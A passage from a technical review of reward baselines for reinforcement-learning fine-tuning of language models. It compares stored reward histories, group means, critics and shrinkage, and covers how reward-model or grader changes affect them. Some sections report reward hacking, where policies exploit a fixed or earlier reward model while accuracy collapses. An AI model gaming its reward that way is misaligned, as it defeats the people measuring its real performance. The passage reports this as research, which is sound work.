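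The new normalization added a further 10.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. SPO makes the advantages in a batch average zero over responses, but its loss averages over tokens. If a response of 100 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and one of 300 tokens has −0.5, the mean is zero over responses and −0.25 over tokens. Ruan and colleagues subtract the token-weighted mean instead. Their result suggests that the length imbalance left by ordinary batch normalization can matter more than exactly how a history down-weights old rewards.

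### Varying how fast the history fades

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the effect of reward age in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They kept GRPO's groups of eight responses and added a reward history like SPO's, discounted by a fixed factor λ each time the prompt came up. With λ = 1, old rewards keep their full weight. They trained Qwen3 base models for four passes through 17,280 maths problems in batches of 128, so each prompt came up four times, 135 batches apart.

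| | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no history | 26.55 | 48.99 |
| λ = 0.25 | 29.00 | 50.44 |
| λ = 0.5 | 29.98 | 50.61 |
| λ = 0.75 | 29.28 | 51.31 |
| λ = 1 | 26.29 | 50.20 |

The scores are average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent. On the smaller model, a history that weighted all past rewards equally lost the gain and scored slightly below plain GRPO. Old rewards did less harm to the larger model. Its training reward rose quickly during the first third of the first pass and then stayed fairly flat, so rewards from earlier passes remained accurate. The smaller model's reward kept changing throughout. On an even smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, λ = 0.25 worked best. These results fit the lag formulas, in which faster change requires a shorter memory.

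Kim and colleagues also estimated the baseline error. During a GRPO run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 128 extra responses each time one of a selected tenth of the prompts came up, to get a good estimate of V(x). They then calculated how far each kind of baseline would have been from that estimate. The mean squared error was lowest at λ = 0.4. At λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, it was higher than for the mean of eight fresh responses. Those baselines included the same eight responses and averaged over more data, but staleness added more error than the extra data removed by reducing noise.

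The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret than the comparison between discounts, because Kim and colleagues also used much wider clipping limits with the history. Accuracy dropped noticeably under the usual limits. Widening the limits did not help GRPO, so they alone do not explain the gain. Kim and colleagues consider a main reason for the improvement to be that a history gives nonzero advantages to degenerate groups. The reported error bars come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so differences of about a point between discounts may be chance. The gap of 3.7 points between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 on the smaller model is stronger evidence that the discount matters.

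Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *PSPO*, using an exponential average. For each prompt, they keep a running mean and standard deviation of rewards, and move both a fraction α of the way toward the current group's values. A cumulative mean gave the lowest accuracy of the settings they tried, and α = 0.99 gave the highest. At that setting, the baseline is 99% the current group's mean, so it is nearly the same as a group baseline.

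Their other results are too noisy to show whether the remaining 1% helped. Smoothing alone beat the unsmoothed version in five of nine combinations of model and algorithm. They also tried two formulas for updating the variance, which differ by only 0.0099 times the squared change in the group mean when α = 0.99. One model's average accuracy was 52.7% with one formula and 56.8% with the other, a gap larger than most of the gains from smoothing. The choice of formula can matter when the stored variance is close to zero, but a gap that large probably reflects variation between runs.

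### When the model forgets a prompt

The success rate on a single prompt often falls during training, even while the average rises. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths with GRPO and tracked its success rate on 600 held-out problems. The average rose by 7.6 points, which was 17.2 points of gains up to each problem's best checkpoint, minus 9.6 points of later losses. Only 4.3% of the problems improved without a detectable decline along the way. Forgetting was also substantial on the training problems.

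They argue that this happens because the policy determines its own training data. As the policy changes, it generates different responses, and the set of prompts that produce groups with mixed rewards changes too. To test this, they collected successful responses from a GRPO run and used them for ordinary supervised training. Presenting the responses in their original order caused more forgetting than shuffling them, in all six combinations of model and task.

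The reward on most individual prompts therefore does not climb steadily. At any moment, the baseline from past rewards will be too low for prompts the model has recently learned and too high for those it has recently forgotten.

Shen and colleagues tried a windowed baseline as a remedy, averaging the last 64 or 128 rewards for a prompt and excluding the current group. Until the window is full, the run uses the ordinary group mean. Suppose the model used to solve a coding problem half the time and suddenly stops solving it. With GRPO, every response now fails, so every advantage is zero. With a full window of 64 rewards, the baseline is still 0.5, so each of the eight failures in the first group gets an advantage of −0.5. The baseline then drops by 1/16 per visit, and after eight visits both it and the advantages are zero.

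The useful signal in this example comes from staleness, since an accurate baseline would be zero immediately. But the signal is weak because it makes the sampled failures less likely without providing information about the right answer, and in on-policy training these updates cancel on average. They can help only by moving the policy away from the failures it has sampled, which may lead it to a success before the older rewards leave the window.

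On coding tasks, both window sizes gave higher accuracy per attempt than GRPO and preserved more of the model's pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. This is somewhat surprising, because a baseline that lags behind the model's improvement could be expected to narrow the model's range of solutions.

Replaying old successes, which adds a small amount of supervised training on correct responses from earlier in the run to each update, protected that range better. Across three models trained on coding, replay raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 13.3 points over GRPO and reduced the unrecovered losses by 2.5 to 3.8 points. The windowed baselines had higher losses and lower pass@64 than replay, although the window of 64 produced larger gains before those losses. A baseline stores only rewards, so it can reflect that the model once solved a problem but does not keep the solution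 for further training.

### How often training returns to a prompt

The coding experiment was unusually favorable to a stored history. The training set had 320 problems and each step used 64 of them, so each problem came up about once every five steps. With eight responses per visit, a window of 64 rewards covers eight visits, or 40 steps. The rewards in it are 22.5 steps old on average. If the success rate climbed by 0.001 per step, as in the running example, the window's mean would lag the current rate by about 0.02. At a 50% success rate, its typical error would be about 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the mean of eight fresh responses.

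The maths runs with the same model family used the same batch size and about 53,000 training problems. Each problem therefore comes up about once every 830 steps, and a window of 64 would take more than 6,600 steps to fill. Shen and colleagues say more generally that on large datasets the method would mostly fall back on the group mean.

The table shows the same calculation for the other runs, assuming that training samples all prompts equally often. A step is one batch of generated responses.

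| Run | Prompts in the set | Prompts per step | Responses per visit | Steps between visits | Steps to record 64 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, ALFWorld | 128 | 128 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Shen and colleagues, coding | 320 | 64 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Xu and Ding, maths | up to 17,400 | 2,048 | 1 | up to 8.5 | up to 540 |
| Ruan and colleagues, maths | 1,500 | 128 | 1 | 12 | 750 |
| Kim and colleagues, maths | 17,280 | 128 | 8 | 135 | 1,080 |
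| Shen and colleagues, maths | 53,000 | 64 | 8 | 830 | 6,600 |

SPO's large batches are part of the reason it can use one response per prompt. With batches of 128, up to 136 steps would pass between visits to the same prompt in the same training set. The number of gradient updates per step also matters. Xu and Ding made eight, so the policy in their run could go through as many as 68 updates between visits, compared with five in the coding run.

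The two maths runs with the longest gaps between visits to a prompt both generated eight responses per visit. Kim and colleagues could therefore combine a current estimate with the old one, which is probably why a history still helped at a gap of 135 steps. With one response per visit, a prompt visited four times would have only four recorded rewards from the entire run.

When visits are this rare, a baseline needs information from other prompts. *BASIS* (2026) gets this information from the current batch. It generates one response per prompt and estimates each prompt's expected reward from the other prompts' rewards, using weights that depend on an initial estimate of every prompt's success rate. A learned critic instead shares information across prompts through its parameters.

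### A critic instead of a stored history

A critic can predict the expected reward for a prompt that it has not seen for 800 steps, or has never seen, because it learns from all the prompts in between. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that critics got a bad reputation from avoidable mistakes in how people train them. Their recipe, BPCO, uses one response per prompt and makes several changes to the usual setup:

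- It restricts the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary critic can predict a success rate above 1 or below 0.
- It trains the critic on the reward that each response actually earned. Common recipes use targets that partly consist of the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic can seem accurate while it mostly reproduces its own errors.
- It limits each update by the change in a token's probability, where PPO limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one.
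- It leaves the advantages unnormalized.

Qi and colleagues added these changes one at a time while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. The standard recipe collapsed, but the finished recipe remained stable. They then tested the finished recipe on larger problems against Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, using the same total number of responses for all methods.

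When trained on about 40,300 maths problems, BPCO achieved higher training reward and higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the group baseline. In tests on two models with 30 billion parameters, it did better on one and about equally well on the other. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but the group baseline eventually caught up. Like SPO, BPCO used one response per prompt, so it trained on more distinct prompts at each step than the group baseline, in this case 16 times as many. The critic may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

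A critic can also use information that a reward history lacks. Because the critic is used only in training, Qi and colleagues could give it the reference answer without giving that answer to the policy. This made the critic's predictions more accurate and sped up learning on the larger maths set. On the small set, it also made the model overfit sooner.

They advise against normalizing advantages across the batch, which SPO does. When a model solves nearly every problem, advantages should shrink and training should slow down, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents this. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation is about 0.1 even with a perfect baseline, so normalization makes every advantage, and any error in it, about ten times larger. Subtracting the batch mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. In their larger maths run, however, removing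 normalization helped only modestly.

The conflict may come from the different baselines. With an accurate critic, the mean advantage is already close to zero, so subtracting it helps little. With a stored history, subtracting the mean advantage removes the baseline's average lag. A run with stored histories might therefore do best to subtract the mean and skip the division, but neither paper tests that combination.

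A critic can also go stale, and it takes more computation and memory to maintain than SPO's history, which needs only two numbers per prompt. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the number of responses ignores the critic's computation and memory. They did not compare BPCO with a stored history, so the experiments do not show how rare visits to a prompt must become before a critic is worth these extra resources.

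## What happens when prompts share one reward history?

When prompts share a reward history, the baseline reflects the average reward across prompts rather than the reward expected for the current prompt. A shared history fills up quickly, so it avoids the long gaps between visits that make per-prompt histories stale. But its baseline is too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. This mismatch is probably a larger source of error than staleness in the published experiments.

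### One running mean for every prompt

The simplest shared history is the mean of all rewards so far. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues used this mean as the baseline for REINFORCE with one response per prompt, and compared that method with RLOO using two or four responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to write summaries and hold helpful and harmless conversations, using rewards from learned reward models. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often each model's output beat a reference text.

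| Win rate, in percent | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with running mean | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The running mean was a respectable baseline. The method that used it scored 0.3 to 3.0 points higher than a policy gradient method with a learned baseline, although the latter also differed in treating each token as a separate action.

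RLOO did better still, but it also had more responses to learn from. If rewards and gradient lengths are roughly independent, averaging an RLOO update over k responses gives the same variance as averaging over k − 1 responses with a perfect baseline, V(x). RLOO with two responses is therefore about as noisy as REINFORCE with one response and that baseline. If both runs used the same number of prompts per step, RLOO's lead of 3.5 to 9.7 points is a rough measure of the harm from errors in the running mean. Those errors included misfit and staleness, and the experiment can't separate the two.

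### Misfit and a changing prompt mix

A shared baseline that doesn't match each prompt's success rate makes updates noisier, even when those rates stay constant. In the earlier example, the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and the other 10%, and both share a baseline of 0.5. A right answer on the easy prompt gets an advantage of +0.5, instead of the +0.1 it would get with its own baseline of 0.9, and a wrong answer on the hard prompt gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. The average squared advantage rises from 0.09 to 0.25 on both prompts, so the updates are nearly three times as noisy.

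Now suppose easy prompts fall from half the mix to a fifth while the policy stays the same. The average reward drops from 0.5 to 0.26, and the shared baseline gradually follows it.

| | Before the change | Just after | After the baseline catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Staleness | 0 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Misfit, easy prompt | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Misfit, hard prompt | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
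| Total error, easy prompt | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Total error, hard prompt | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.16 |

Once the baseline catches up, it is no longer stale, and its average squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.10 because most prompts are now hard. But it becomes less accurate for the easy prompts that remain.

A changing mix of prompts can also hide improvement. If a sampler keeps replacing solved prompts with harder ones, the average reward may stay near 0.5 throughout the run while the success rate on each prompt climbs. The shared baseline is then not stale, because the average it tracks has not moved. Almost all of its error is misfit, the gap between that average and each prompt's own success rate.

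### How BV-Blend mixes history with the current group

BV-Blend, which Chang and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps one reward history for each cluster of similar prompts and mixes it with the usual group baseline. Each of their training runs used 16 prompts per step for 500 steps, or 8,000 in total, from a set of 45,000 maths problems. If training draws problems without repeats, a per-prompt history would never be used, which is one reason someone might want to pool prompts.

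The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a frozen text encoder turns sample prompts into vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm (K-means) groups them. The clusters then stay fixed, and each training prompt joins the nearest one.
2. For each cluster, BV-Blend keeps moving averages of the reward, the squared reward and the number of rewards per batch, N. The first two give a historical mean μₕ and variance vₕ.
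3. It computes the standard error of the historical mean, √(vₕ/N), and turns this into a confidence weight w = e^(−standard error/T). The setting T controls how quickly confidence falls as the standard error grows.
4. The policy generates eight responses to the prompt, with mean reward μ_g and variance v_g. The baseline is wμₕ + (1 − w)μ_g, and each advantage is the reward minus this baseline, divided by √(wvₕ + (1 − w)v_g).
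5. After updating the policy, BV-Blend adds the new rewards to the cluster's averages. A cluster with no history gets w = 0, so its first batch uses only the group's statistics.

Suppose a cluster has a historical mean of 0.4, a variance of 0.24 and N = 24. The standard error is 0.1, and if T is also 0.1, w is 0.37. The policy answers a new prompt from this cluster correctly six times out of eight. The blended baseline is 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the group alone. Correct responses get an advantage of +0.83 and wrong ones get −1.37, while GRPO would give them +0.58 and −1.73.

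If all eight responses are wrong, GRPO gives each one a zero advantage, while BV-Blend gives each one about −0.50. When every response in a group earns the same reward c, BV-Blend's advantage is √w(c − μₕ)/√vₕ. With right-or-wrong rewards, all-wrong groups therefore get a negative advantage and all-correct groups a positive one. The size depends heavily on the cluster. In a cluster with a historical mean of 0.9, each of eight wrong responses gets −3√w, even if the prompt is much harder than its neighbours.

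### What the confidence weight leaves out

The standard error measures sampling noise, and its formula doesn't include time. If a cluster is absent for 100 steps, its history gets older but its weight w stays the same. Chang and colleagues list slow change within a cluster as an assumption of their analysis. They add that the weight should reduce reliance on history when uncertainty is high, but the weight doesn't account for uncertainty caused by drift.

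Uniform rewards also produce high confidence. With right-or-wrong rewards, vₕ is close to μₕ(1 − μₕ), so for a given N, confidence is highest in clusters that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A breakthrough would make the history most misleading in the clusters that the policy had consistently failed.

After repeated failures in a cluster, a single success can receive a very large advantage. Each time a cluster appears and all its rewards are 0, the update rule cuts the historical variance to a tenth of its previous value. Suppose this variance starts at 0.25, T is 0.1 and the cluster contributes eight rewards to each batch. After the first batch and five more with only failures, w is above 0.99 and the historical variance is almost zero. If one response in the next group succeeds, its advantage is about 40, whereas GRPO would give it 2.6. These settings are assumed,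 because Chang and colleagues do not give their values for T or the starting variance. They do not report such spikes, and clipping the gradient's norm could limit the damage.

The standard error also does not reflect misfit. If half the prompts in a cluster have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, eight responses to one easy prompt might give a mean near 0.9 and a standard error of about 0.11. But a mean from one prompt typically differs from the cluster's average by about 0.41. The formula treats the eight responses as independent samples of the cluster, although they reveal little about its other prompts.

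BV-Blend's history is also very short. Chang and colleagues use an update rate of 0.9, and their formula applies it to the newest batch:

new mean = 0.1 × old mean + 0.9 × batch mean

The latest batch that contained the cluster therefore gets 90% of the weight, and the one before it gets 9%. On average, the rewards are only 1.1 appearances old. Some moving-average code uses 0.9 as the fraction of the old average to keep, which would make the average age ten appearances. The paper's pseudocode refers to the printed formula, but the paper doesn't link to any code, so readers can't check whether the experiments followed it.

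The age in training steps depends on the number of clusters, which Chang and colleagues also do not report. With 100 equally common clusters and 16 prompts per step, a cluster appears about once every seven steps. If rewards climb by 0.001 per step, as in the running example, the lag is below 0.01 with the printed formula and about 0.07 with the other convention.

### Do old rewards explain the ablation?

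Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several ways of choosing w. The scores are averages over six sets of maths results, in percent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no history | 45.5 |
| Fixed mixture, w = 0.5 | 43.7 |
| w based only on the historical variance | 49.1 |
| w based only on the number of rewards | 49.7 |
| Full method, w based on the standard error | 51.7 |

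Fixing the weight on history at one half lowered the score by 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues conclude that training should use history selectively. The result supports this, but the drop probably happened because the history came from prompts with different success rates, not because it was old. If success rates within a cluster have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the history comes mostly from one other prompt, equal weighting typically moves the baseline about 0.21 away from the current prompt's success rate. Staleness would add an error of about 0.004, given the update rule as printed and 100 clusters.

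The fixed mixture also gives most degenerate groups a nonzero advantage, yet it did worse than GRPO, so restoring a signal to those groups is not enough if the signal is poor. Kim and colleagues credited much of their improvement to such groups, but their method used each prompt's own reward history. Chang and colleagues report that BV-Blend gives more prompts a usable signal than GRPO. They count a signal as usable whenever the divisor is not close to zero. The fixed mixture would also do well on that measure, since half of its squared divisor comes from the historical variance.

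The full method's 6.2-point gain is harder to explain. Chang and colleagues do not report the typical value of w, so the full method may have done better only because it used less history than the fixed mixture. They also compared three formulas for converting the standard error into a weight. On AIME 2024, the exponential formula scored 34.2%, a formula that always gives history more weight scored 32.5%, and one that always gives it less scored 30.1%. An intermediate amount of history may therefore work best, and testing several fixed weights could show whether the weight needs to adapt.

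Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, acknowledge that their main tables have no error bars or statistics from repeated runs, so the 1.8-point loss could be due to chance. The 6.2-point gain is less likely to be due to chance, but the gains over the best competing method were smaller on three other models, at 1.6 to 2.8 points.

### KRPO does not use past training steps

In *Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced KRPO, which replaces the group mean with a Kalman filter. The April 2026 version of KRPO resets the filter for every prompt and runs it only through the twelve rewards in the current group, one at a time. The filter keeps nothing for the next training step, although Chang and colleagues describe it as smoothing the baseline across steps. KRPO's results are therefore not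 evidence about stale baselines.

The order of those twelve responses is arbitrary, and nothing drifts between them. With the default noise settings, and if the filter gives no weight to its initial estimate, the Kalman gain for the nth reward is close to 1/n, so the baseline is nearly the running mean of the group.

The accuracy gains were still large on some tasks. The first four rows are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last two are for Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic of normal difficulty.

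| Accuracy, in percent | GRPO | KRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, normal | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| Arithmetic, hard | 18.6 | 20.9 |
| OpenMath-Instruct, normal | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| OpenMath-Instruct, hard | 34.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 69.0 | 88.5 |

A change of scale may explain part of the improvement. KRPO divides each advantage by the square root of the filter's variance P. This variance depends on the noise settings and the number of rewards so far, but not on their values. At the default settings, the divisor falls from 0.1 to about 0.03 over the twelve responses. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, KRPO's advantages are typically about 12 times as large as GRPO's.

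Adam would largely cancel a uniform change in the size of the gradient. But the loss also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Wang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for GRPO and KRPO. The penalty was therefore much weaker relative to the rewards in KRPO, and the KRPO model did move slightly further from its starting point. KRPO's rewards were much worse when they raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.05, although removing the penalty also hurt. A GRPO run with a weaker penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the filter.

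The scoring also gives half credit to an answer that contains the right number along with other text, so a model can improve its score by answering more briefly. Adding a short instruction before each hard arithmetic problem raised KRPO's accuracy from 20.9% to 40.6%, a much larger change than switching from GRPO to KRPO produced.

Wang and colleagues also tried constant baselines shared by all prompts. On hard arithmetic, a baseline of 0 gave 11.9% accuracy, while baselines of 3 and 6 gave 0.3% and 0%. They chose 3 and 6 because twelve rewards can add up to 12. A single reward is at most 1, so if the training code subtracted these baselines from single rewards, even a correct answer would have had a strongly negative advantage. The collapse shows the danger of a baseline above every possible reward, but not how well a constant near the average reward would work.

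### Borrowing from the current batch

Prompts can share information without a reward history. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) describes a shrinkage baseline, which mixes each prompt's mean reward with the mean of the current batch. In synchronous training, every reward in the baseline comes from the current policy, prompt mix and reward source, so there is no history to go stale.

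The method trades the noise in a prompt's mean against the misfit of the batch mean. Zeng and colleagues derive the weight λ on the batch mean that minimizes the baseline's mean squared error:

λ = (n − 1)/n × noise/(noise + spread)

Here n is the number of prompts in the batch, "noise" is the average variance of the prompt means, and "spread" is the variance of V(x) between prompts. The prompt mean excludes the response being scored, and the batch mean and the estimate of λ exclude the whole prompt, which keeps the gradient unbiased.

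Suppose the average success rate is 0.5, the standard deviation between prompts is 0.3, and the policy gives four responses to each of 64 prompts. The spread is 0.09 and the noise, based on the three other responses, is about 0.053, so λ = 0.37. Shrinkage reduces the baseline's typical error from 0.23 to 0.18, about what RLOO would achieve with six responses per prompt. The batch mean alone would have an error of about 0.30.

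Shrinkage reduced gradient variance by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO across four training runs. Accuracy improved by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% on competition maths and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. With a learned reward model, shrinkage also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v0.1 from 55.3% to 56.7%.

The most careful comparison used a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with five random seeds for each setting. Shrinkage had the highest average accuracy with two, four and eight responses per prompt, beating the next-best baseline by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The weight on the batch mean was lower with more responses per prompt, and it fell during training as the policy's answers became more consistent.

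Shrinkage requires at least two responses per prompt, because with only one there is no other reward to compute a prompt mean from. *BASIS* avoids this requirement.

The same reasoning gives a better weight for mixing a reward history with a group mean. If their errors are independent, the weight on history that minimizes squared error is

w = G/(G + H)

where G is the group mean's squared error and H is the history's. H has to include squared lag and misfit as well as sampling noise. Suppose the group mean has a typical error of 0.18, and the history has 0.1 of noise, 0.1 of lag and 0.3 of misfit. The best weight on history is 0.23, which reduces the baseline's typical error to 0.16. If the formula counted only sampling noise, it would set the weight to 0.76 and raise the error to 0.26, making the blend less accurate than the group mean alone.

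## What happens when the reward model or grader itself changes?

When the reward model or grader changes, a historical baseline can become wrong from one training step to the next, because it is based on rewards from the old version. A group baseline avoids this problem as long as the same version scores every response in the group.

### How often reward sources change

Training on human feedback often happens in rounds, with a new reward model for each. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected new comparisons between the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model on them, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges.

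Retraining the reward model helped. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point got negative scores from the simulated judge. By the fourth round, policies that had moved as far still got positive scores, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. But when each round continued from the previous round's policy, a better reward model did not reliably fix a policy that had learned to exploit an earlier one. These runs used a critic, so they don't show how retraining affects a historical baseline.

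Other systems change the reward model far more often. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated it at every step of a GRPO run on maths problems. Each update trained the reward model to give a higher score to a response that a rule-based checker had accepted than to a copy altered to reach a wrong answer. With a fixed reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. With the updated one, it rose to 42.7%, about the same as the 42.2% from the rule-based checker alone. In the matching run with a Qwen model, rewards from the fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy collapsed, while rewards from the updated one stayed near 0.5.

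Rubrics can change during training too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, which a language model graded against a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. Whenever a question came up, another language model compared eight new reports and proposed criteria that separated the better ones from the worse. The researchers then dropped any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, and kept at most five of the rest. Over 4,000 steps, each question came up 14 or 15 times, about 276 steps apart, usually with a different rubric. Using only the initial criteria lowered average benchmark scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

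This kind of rubric gets harder as the model improves. Suppose all criteria have equal weight, and a report meets four of the five permanent criteria and all five added ones, so it scores 0.9. If the other reports also meet the added five, training replaces those criteria with five new ones. If the same report meets only two of the new criteria, its score falls to 0.6. A baseline taken from earlier rewards for that question would then be 0.3 too high, even though the report had not changed.

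Shao and colleagues also switched off a separate reward for citations after step 650, because it had levelled off and was slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped. The run used GRPO, so its baselines needed no adjustment at either point.

Repairing an answer checker could cause an equally abrupt jump in reward. Hong and colleagues compared two checkers on 1,098 maths answers, half of them correct. The rule-based checker accepted 360 and a language model accepted 601. If a run switched from the first checker to the second on answers like these, the average reward would jump from 0.33 to 0.55 without any change in the answers. The jump would be uneven, since most of it would come from correct answers in formats that the first checker could not parse.

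### Offset, scale and ranking

Suppose four responses to a prompt, A to D, score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the historical baseline is correct at 0.5. The table shows the advantages just before and just after three possible changes to the reward model. The group advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Change | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages with a group baseline | Advantages with the historical baseline |
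|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 | −0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 |
| 0.3 added to every score | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.4, +0.5 |
| Every score doubled | 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 | −0.4, −0.2, +0.2, +0.4 | +0.1, +0.3, +0.7, +0.9 |
| A and D swapped | 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 |

When the new reward model adds 0.3 to every score, the group mean also rises by 0.3, so the advantages stay the same. But the historical baseline stays at 0.5, so even the worst response gets a positive advantage.

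Offsets like this are likely whenever a reward model learns from comparisons, because the usual training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Wolf and colleagues also started each new reward model with a random output layer. Nothing in that procedure keeps the average score the same from one round to the next. Hong and colleagues map scores into the range from 0 to 1, which limits the size of an offset but doesn't prevent one.

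In on-policy training, the offset cancels out of the average update, but it can add a lot of noise. In this example, the average squared advantage rises from 0.025 to 0.115, which makes updates more than four times as noisy if reward and gradient length are uncorrelated. For right-or-wrong rewards at a 50% success rate, the same baseline error would raise the average squared advantage by only 36%. Reward-model scores can vary much less within a prompt than right-or-wrong rewards do, so a modest offset can be large relative to that variation.

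Response B should have a negative advantage, but it won't have one again until the baseline's remaining error drops below 0.1. With the averages from the running example, that takes 44 rewards for the exponential average (α = 0.025) and 53 for the window of 79. A cumulative mean over 500 earlier rewards needs 1,000 more.

A stricter reward model has the opposite effect. If it subtracts 0.3 from every score, all four responses get negative advantages. The updates then discourage even the policy's best responses.

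Doubling the scores doubles both their average and their spread. The historical baseline is then 0.5 too low, and even after it adjusts, every advantage is still twice its old size. GRPO cancels the doubling because it divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO and Dr. GRPO skip that division, so their advantages double, which halves the relative strength of any KL penalty.

Adam can partly compensate for a change in scale, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found for agents that play Atari games, but it needs time to adjust. If a steady gradient suddenly doubles, Adam's updates grow by at most 11% when β2, the decay rate for its average of squared gradients, is 0.95, the value that Shao and colleagues used. With the common default of 0.999, the updates grow by nearly 90% and take hundreds of steps to shrink back.

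Swapping the scores of A and D leaves the mean and spread unchanged, so the historical baseline is still exactly right. But training now reinforces A and discourages D, and no baseline can prevent this, because a baseline subtracts the same number from every response to a prompt. This change is the purpose of retraining if the new ranking is better, but if it is worse, an accurate baseline only helps the policy learn the wrong preference more efficiently.

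Real changes usually combine all three effects. For example, removing a citation reward lowers the average score, but it lowers the scores of well-cited reports the most, so it also changes the ranking.

Group baselines can fail if the reward model or grader changes while a group is being scored. Suppose the old reward model scores four of eight equally good responses, and the new one, which scores every response 0.3 higher, scores the other four. The group mean rises by only 0.15, so the first four responses get advantages of −0.15 and the others get +0.15. This could happen in an asynchronous system that scores each response as soon as it finishes.

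### Why policy-based forgetting misses the change

SPO's forgetting rate depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it does not change when only the reward source changes. This is worst late in training, when the policy may be moving so little that SPO keeps 96% of the old evidence at each visit, the most its limits allow.

At that rate, an offset of 0.3 halves after about 17 visits to a prompt. In Xu and Ding's maths run, where visits are up to 8.5 steps apart, that would take up to 145 steps. Even with the fastest forgetting SPO allows, halving would take about five visits, or up to 44 steps.

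SPO's batch normalization removes the whole error at first, while every baseline is 0.3 too low. But the baselines then recover at different speeds, because SPO samples some prompts up to 11 times as often as others. At the slowest forgetting rate, a prompt's baseline is still 0.29 too low after one visit and 0.19 too low after 11, so subtracting a single mean can't correct both.

SPO++ reduces the weight of past rewards with each new policy version, and in its maths runs they lost more than half their weight between visits to a prompt. If a grader change left the baseline off by 0.3, the error would fall to about 0.13 after one visit and 0.06 after two. This correction is much faster, but only because the baseline gives little weight to older rewards. For the first response after the change, the baseline is still off by the full 0.3.

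### Repairing the history

The simplest repair is to delete the history when the source changes. A history shared across prompts is easy to replace, because one batch of 128 responses gives a new average. A per-prompt history takes many more responses to replace. Rebuilding SPO's initial estimates, with eight responses per prompt, would take up to 139,000 responses. A run could instead use group baselines until the history refills, but it would have to sample several responses per prompt until then.

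Whether to delete the reward history depends on how much the average reward shifts. A shift of 0.3 gives the old baseline a squared error of 0.09. For right-or-wrong rewards with a variance of 0.25, an average of three new rewards has a smaller expected squared error. If the shift is 0.05, a new average needs about 100 rewards to do better, so keeping the history makes more sense.

Rescoring keeps more information. If the run has stored its old responses, the new reward model or grader can score them again, and the baseline can use the new scores. This accounts for offsets, scale changes and ranking changes, as well as shifts that differ between prompts. It doesn't remove the staleness caused by the policy's improvement, because the responses still come from older policies.

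Rescoring 139,000 responses takes little compute when the grader is a program that compares final answers, but a rubric with ten criteria, each needing its own call to a language model, would require about 1.4 million calls. Shao and colleagues had already found the calls for their citation reward slow enough to justify switching it off.

A cheaper option is to score a fixed probe set, a few hundred saved responses, with both the old and the new source. If the old scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the new ones have μ₂ and σ₂, the run can convert each stored baseline to the new scale:

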